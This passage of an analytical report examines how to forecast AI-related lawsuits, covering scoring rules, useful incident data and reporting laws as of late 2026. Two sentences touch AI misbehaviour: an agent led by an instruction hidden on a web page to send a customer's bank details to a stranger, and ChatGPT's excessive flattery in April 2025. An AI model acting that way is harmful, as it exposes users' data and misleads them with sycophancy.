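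Once a wave of lawsuits has begun, actuaries forecast its size by multiplying the expected number of injuries by the share of victims who will sue. For asbestos, the number of injuries (*E* × *h* in the earlier formula) was easier to predict than the share who would sue (the five probabilities). Epidemiologists in the early 1980s projected future mesothelioma deaths fairly well. But the planners of a trust for victims of Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, expected at most about 100,000 claims when it opened in 1988. It received several times as many. Most of the extra claims came from people who were less seriously ill, whose decision to sue depended on lawyers, screening and the chance of payment.

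Scientific literature is less useful for forecasting lawsuits over AI. Asbestos diseases take decades to develop, which gives researchers time to study them, but a chatbot may change every few months. A plaintiff poisoned by a chemical usually needs studies to persuade a court that it can cause the illness, while an author or a rejected applicant can sue without epidemiology. The studies of face recognition and of Optum's program were also an uneven guide to who would sue. Praedicat's method fits chatbot injuries best, since companies will probably dispute whether a chatbot can cause a suicide.

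### How to score a forecast

None of the litigation forecasts included a probability, so they can only be scored as right or wrong. A usable forecast needs a fixed question, such as which type of claim will account for the most new American AI lawsuits filed in 2027, as listed by one named tracker on 31 March 2028. The categories must also be defined in advance. J.S. Held's two statements on copyright show how far a ranking can move without a clear definition.

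The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, compares probabilities with outcomes:

BS = Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

Here *p*ₖ is the probability given to category *k*, and *o*ₖ is 1 for the category that came first and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The table compares an invented forecast with the simplest baseline, a prediction that the leading claim in 2026 will lead again.

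| | Forecaster | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 60% | 100% |
| Chatbot injuries | 25% | 0% |
| Automated decisions | 5% | 0% |
| Investor losses | 5% | 0% |
| Other | 5% | 0% |
| **Score if copyright leads** | 0.23 | 0 |
| **Score if chatbot injuries lead** | 0.93 | 2 |

If copyright leads, the forecaster scores 0.4² + 0.25² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.23, which is worse than the baseline. The forecaster does better on average only if copyright's true chance of leading is below about 82%, assuming that chatbot injuries would otherwise come first. A careful analyst could easily do worse than the baseline for several years in a row, because the type of claim with the most filings seldom changes from year to year.

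Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes the probabilities in the first column expects a score of 0.57 by stating them and 0.80 by exaggerating copyright to 100%. For a yes-or-no question the score is (*p* − *o*)², from 0 to 1. A prediction stated as a certainty, as Gartner's was, gets the worst possible score of 1 if it fails. The same prediction stated at 70% would score 0.49 if it failed.

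The choice of measure can affect a forecast's score more than the forecaster's skill does. In the 2026 figures, copyright led in filings, hiring probably led in claimants, and investor suits led in alleged losses. The same probabilities would have scored 0.23 if judged by filings and 1.33 if judged by either claimants or alleged losses.

Forecasts of counts need a different scoring rule. Statisticians score a 90% interval by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the true number falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If AIID records 1,000 incidents in 2030, the hackathon team's interval of 1,250 to 2,500 will score 1,250 + 20 × 250 = 6,250. An interval of 900 to 3,000 would score only 2,100, because it is wider but contains the true number.

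One question a year is too few to distinguish skill from luck. A forecaster can get more questions from the same ranking by splitting it into pairs, such as whether chatbot suits will outnumber investor suits, and giving each question a probability. Five categories make ten pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, since one surge in copyright filings would decide the four that include copyright.

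## Which data would improve the forecasts

Scoring can show which forecasters to trust, but it can't supply the facts they lack. Companies, insurers and courts already hold most of those facts. Six kinds of data would help, listed roughly from most to least valuable: exposure figures, user complaints and near misses, insurance claims, links between incidents and court cases, logs, and safety test results.

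### Exposure figures from providers

Waymo publishes its mileage, but outsiders have no comparable running total of the job applications that Workday's disputed features score, the nursing stays whose length nH Predict estimates, or the operations that use TruDi.

Data on how often a device is used would change how forecasters interpret a rising number of incident reports. Reports on TruDi rose from about three a year before its AI update to about 25 a year after it. If, for example, surgeons used TruDi in 10,000 operations a year before the update and 80,000 a year after it, the number of reports per operation barely changed, and future lawsuits should follow sales. If they used it in 10,000 operations a year throughout, reports became about eight times as frequent per operation, and lawsuits should tail off some time after the manufacturer fixes the software.

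For chatbots, exposure figures alone would help less. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harm per at-risk conversation in 2025 was about 0.18 to 1.7 times its 2024 level. Exact exposure figures would narrow that range only to about 0.21 to 1.5, while exact harm figures would narrow it to about 0.32 to 0.99, barely ruling out a rise. Chatbot providers could supply both, because a company that can count risky conversations can also ask clinicians to grade a random sample of the replies.

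Companies treat usage data as a commercial secret, and regulators have been reluctant to demand it, as NHTSA was with mileage. Only a few companies would have to cooperate, though, because three model providers dominate business use. Trout and colleagues want insurers to obtain usage data from these providers and adjust premiums as a customer's use grows, much as some car insurers charge by the mile. Insurers would then know the exposure, but outside forecasters would know it only if somebody published the totals.

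### Complaints and near misses

Users can complain long before anyone sues, and sometimes before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Providers have such reports in their support tickets, bug reports and flagged replies. Monthly counts of each type of complaint, published alongside exposure, might have given more warning of the self-harm suits than AIID's few entries. Companies don't publish these counts because of the legal risk that McGregor describes, and because a competitor that collected fewer complaints would look safer.

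Records of near misses are even scarcer, since AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. Aviation is the usual model. In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had made a similar mistake six weeks earlier and escaped, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA took over collecting the reports the next year so that pilots would not have to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

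NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before it publishes anything. The FAA can't use a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports. Trout and colleagues call such programmes highly effective, although their effect is hard to separate from everything else that made flying safer.

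Denmark's experience suggests that people report more incidents when the law protects them. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year until a 2001 law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. They filed more than 900 in the first year under the law. A forecaster who knew only the totals would have mistaken this increase for a 60-fold rise in danger. A new AI reporting system would need several years of steady operation before its counts could show a trend.

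### Insurance claims, including settled ones

Public records miss much of the money paid in AI litigation because companies such as Tesla settle on confidential terms. Insurers know the amounts of the settlements they paid for. The best precedent for sharing this information is the Closed Claims Project, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists began in the mid-1980s, when its members paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. Insurers opened their files on finished claims, and practising anaesthetists read each file and completed a standard form.

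In an early analysis of about 1,100 claims, the reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented nearly a third of the injuries, and that two devices, one that measures oxygen in the blood and one that measures carbon dioxide in the breath, would have prevented more than nine in ten of those. The society made both standard around 1990. Deaths from anaesthesia and inflation-adjusted premiums fell sharply. The project doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the society had issued its first monitoring standards in 1986 and drugs and training also improved.

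The files also showed how often insurers paid claims, which a litigation forecaster needs to know. Insurers paid more than 80% of claims for serious injuries when the reviewers thought the care was poor, and still paid about 40% when they thought it was adequate. A similar study of AI claims would replace guesses about *q*, the chance of winning, with a measured rate for each kind of harm. Like the original project, which had no count of anaesthetics given, it would not show how common the harm was.

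Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents, combining public reports with their customers' records. Insurers care about harms that lead to claims, so they would leave out the diffuse social harms that fill other databases. In the United States, antitrust law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling claims data. The main obstacle is that each insurer hopes its own data will give it a pricing advantage. Trout and colleagues answer that AI data goes out of date within months, so the advantage won't last. But if the data goes out of date that quickly, the pool is also less useful, since a claim may take years to close.

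Cyber insurers had the same rivalry and pooled their data late, through CyberAcuView, a partnership major insurers formed in 2021. It is hard to tell whether this has improved their predictions. Insurance still covers at most a tenth of the economy's cyber losses. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, argues in Tufts Now that past AI claims will often be a weak guide to the most important future risks, though she expects better disclosure to let insurers cover more.

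An AI claims pool would also require adjusters to start marking which claims involve AI, because most cover for AI is still silent, meaning that the policies don't mention it. The pool would miss any payments made without insurers, which may include the largest ones. According to Wolff, OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need, and Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own money for the settlement with authors.

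### Links from incidents to court cases

Linking each incident to any resulting lawsuit would take the least work. The incident databases, litigation trackers and court dockets needed are public. At ten minutes an entry, searching the dockets for all of AIID's roughly 1,800 incidents would take about 300 hours. Each link should include the date the incident became public, the filing date and the outcome.

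These dates would let analysts discard entries that editors created from lawsuits, and measure how often and how quickly the remaining incidents lead to lawsuits. Analysts would have to compare incidents of the same age. If 12 of 300 incidents from 2024 have led to a suit but only 5 of 360 from 2026 have, the rate seems to have fallen from 4% to 1.4%. But families often take two years to sue, so too little time has passed to compare the 2026 incidents with the earlier ones.

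Nobody is responsible for maintaining such links. State courts keep separate dockets, many of them hard to search, and arbitration leaves no public record. Links are less valuable than insurance claims because they don't show how much a secret settlement paid, but they are still the best place to begin because a volunteer could start on them right away.

### Logs and safety tests

Logs can show whether the AI caused a harm, which helps determine whom the victim can sue. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act on their own through tools such as a browser. Investigators would need records of the agent's activity, documents on how the developer built it, and information about its tools. Suppose an agent sends a customer's bank details to a stranger. The cause could be a malicious instruction hidden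 on a web page, weak filtering by the developer, or excessive access granted by the business that deployed the agent, and the customer would have a different defendant in each case.

Public databases seldom hold system logs, because developers don't volunteer them and they can reveal users' private conversations. The logs may also be gone by the time a case begins. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but a family may take two years to sue. Logs don't always show what caused a failure. After OpenAI made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, it concluded only that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, might have combined to produce the problem.

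Safety tests can warn of failures before they happen in use. Developers and outside evaluators hold the results, and insurers could treat them as what Trout and colleagues call "quasi-actuarial data". Nuclear insurance gives some reason to think this could work. Insurers had almost no accidents to learn from, but they relied on inspections and engineers to estimate the rate of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years. A government report from the same period estimated one in 20,000, but a later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

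A forecaster could use test results to adjust *h*, the harm per unit of use, on the day a company releases a new model. But many tests, like OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to suicidal users, overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use, and companies choose which results to publish. Test results rank last because even accurate tests can't show who will notice the harm or find a lawyer, as the studies of face recognition and hospital software showed.

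### What the law now requires

Governments have begun to demand some of this information, but little of it will reach the public.

| Measure | What it covers | Deadline | Status, December 2026 | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Main high-risk rules delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No individual reports; authorities must keep them confidential |
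| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yearly reports from a state office |
| US bill H.R. 9333 | Flaws in AI systems, reported voluntarily | None | Not enacted | Undecided |

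It is unclear when the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, Article 73, takes effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. But the amended text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not delay Article 73, so read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules that define a high-risk system have not yet started, however, so the duty probably covers no systems until they do. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025, but a Council of the EU document that November still listed it as in preparation.

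When reports arrive, their number will be a poor guide to trends in harm. The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly, though those that public authorities use must comply by 2030. The count will therefore rise as companies replace old software, even if harm stays constant. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a report of an injury like Erin Ralph's would go to device regulators. Companion chatbots are not on the list of high-risk systems, although a separate rule requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

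California's incident reporting law covers catastrophes and loss of control, so it would have recorded almost none of the harms behind today's lawsuits, such as a teenager's suicide, a wrongful arrest or a rejected job application. New York adopted California's definition, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for advanced models.

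H.R. 9333, which Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced on 18 June 2026, would reach further (U.S. Congress, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026). A revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a national database of flaws, including those that have harmed nobody. For actual incidents, the institute would only bring interested parties together to consider voluntary tracking. It would report to Congress within three years. The text doesn't give people who report flaws immunity or confidentiality, the features that made NASA's aviation reporting system work.

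The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill, which will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. A week after H.R. 9333 was introduced, a member introduced a separate bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). PYMNTS reports that a draft of a broader law would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. In November, Beyer and two colleagues released another outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

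### Confidential or public reporting

The main dispute is over who should see the reports. McGregor favours the aviation approach, in which people admit mistakes because they expect the system to prevent a repeat, not punish them. The Danish figures support him. But a confidential system does little for a patient who wants to know whether others had the same injury. NASA also removes details that could identify an airline, so a similar AI database might show a forecaster which failures were becoming common but not which company would be sued.

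Public notices, by contrast, give forecasters a dated and complete signal. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when hackers take their data, and other states followed. Lawyers often file class actions within days of a notice. But these laws also give companies a reason to define a breach as narrowly as they can. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation, and note that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest.

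Near-miss reports should probably stay confidential, because there is no victim who needs to know and secrecy yields more reports. Once somebody has been seriously hurt, the basic facts should be public. Crash investigation shows how to limit the legal risk of publishing them. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings, and federal law bars its conclusions about the cause from civil trials but allows its factual reports as evidence. An AI regulator could publish what happened and keep a company's own analysis of the cause out of court. Plaintiffs would object that this analysis is often their best evidence, so the protection should not extend to documents the company would have written anyway.

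McGregor advises governments to start by collecting data on security incidents, such as attacks that take over an AI system. Governments already know how to do this, and few companies oppose it, whereas a register of harms could increase powerful firms' liabilities. The advice is politically sensible but would do little to improve litigation forecasts. Security failures can lead to data-breach suits, but none of the large groups of AI lawsuits so far (over copyright, hiring, chatbots and crashes) is mainly about security. McGregor also concedes that security methods fit other kinds of incident badly, so a security register is less likely to grow into a general one. Regulators could instead start with user complaints, which companies already collect.

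### A minimal record

An incident record designed for litigation forecasts could be short. Trout and colleagues list fields that insurers would want, including the type of system, the harm, the estimated losses and any known cause. Their list does not mention exposure or court cases. The ten fields below add both and leave out the cause, so a company could complete most of them without admitting fault. The incident shown is invented.

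| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Date of the event | 4 May to 19 June 2026 |
| 2. Date the record became public | 2 July 2026 |
| 3. First source | A rejected tenant's complaint to a state regulator, not a lawyer or a news story |
| 4. System, developer and deployer | Tenant-screening program, version 3.2; a software company; a landlord with 90 buildings |
| 5. People affected and their relationship to the companies | 1,200 applicants for flats; no contract with the software company |
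| 6. Harm and estimated loss | The program matched them with strangers' eviction records; about $300 each in fees and temporary housing |
| 7. Place and relevant law | Ohio; federal Fair Credit Reporting Act; generally two years to sue after discovering the violation |
| 8. Exposure in the same period | 40,000 applicants screened |
| 9. Logs | Match scores and source records, kept until 19 December 2026 |
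| 10. Claims and cases, with dates and outcomes | Two demand letters on 14 August 2026; no lawsuit by 1 December |

The program failed 3% of the people it screened. No applicant would sue alone over $300, but a class of 1,200 could win between $120,000 and $1.2 million under the act's damages for wilful violations. With a 40% chance of winning, the expected award is between $48,000 and $480,000, so a lawyer who expects to spend $200,000 would take the case only if an award near the top of the range seemed likely. The size of the award may depend on whether the software company knew about the false matches and kept selling the program. The logs could help show this, but the company will be free to delete them in 18 days.
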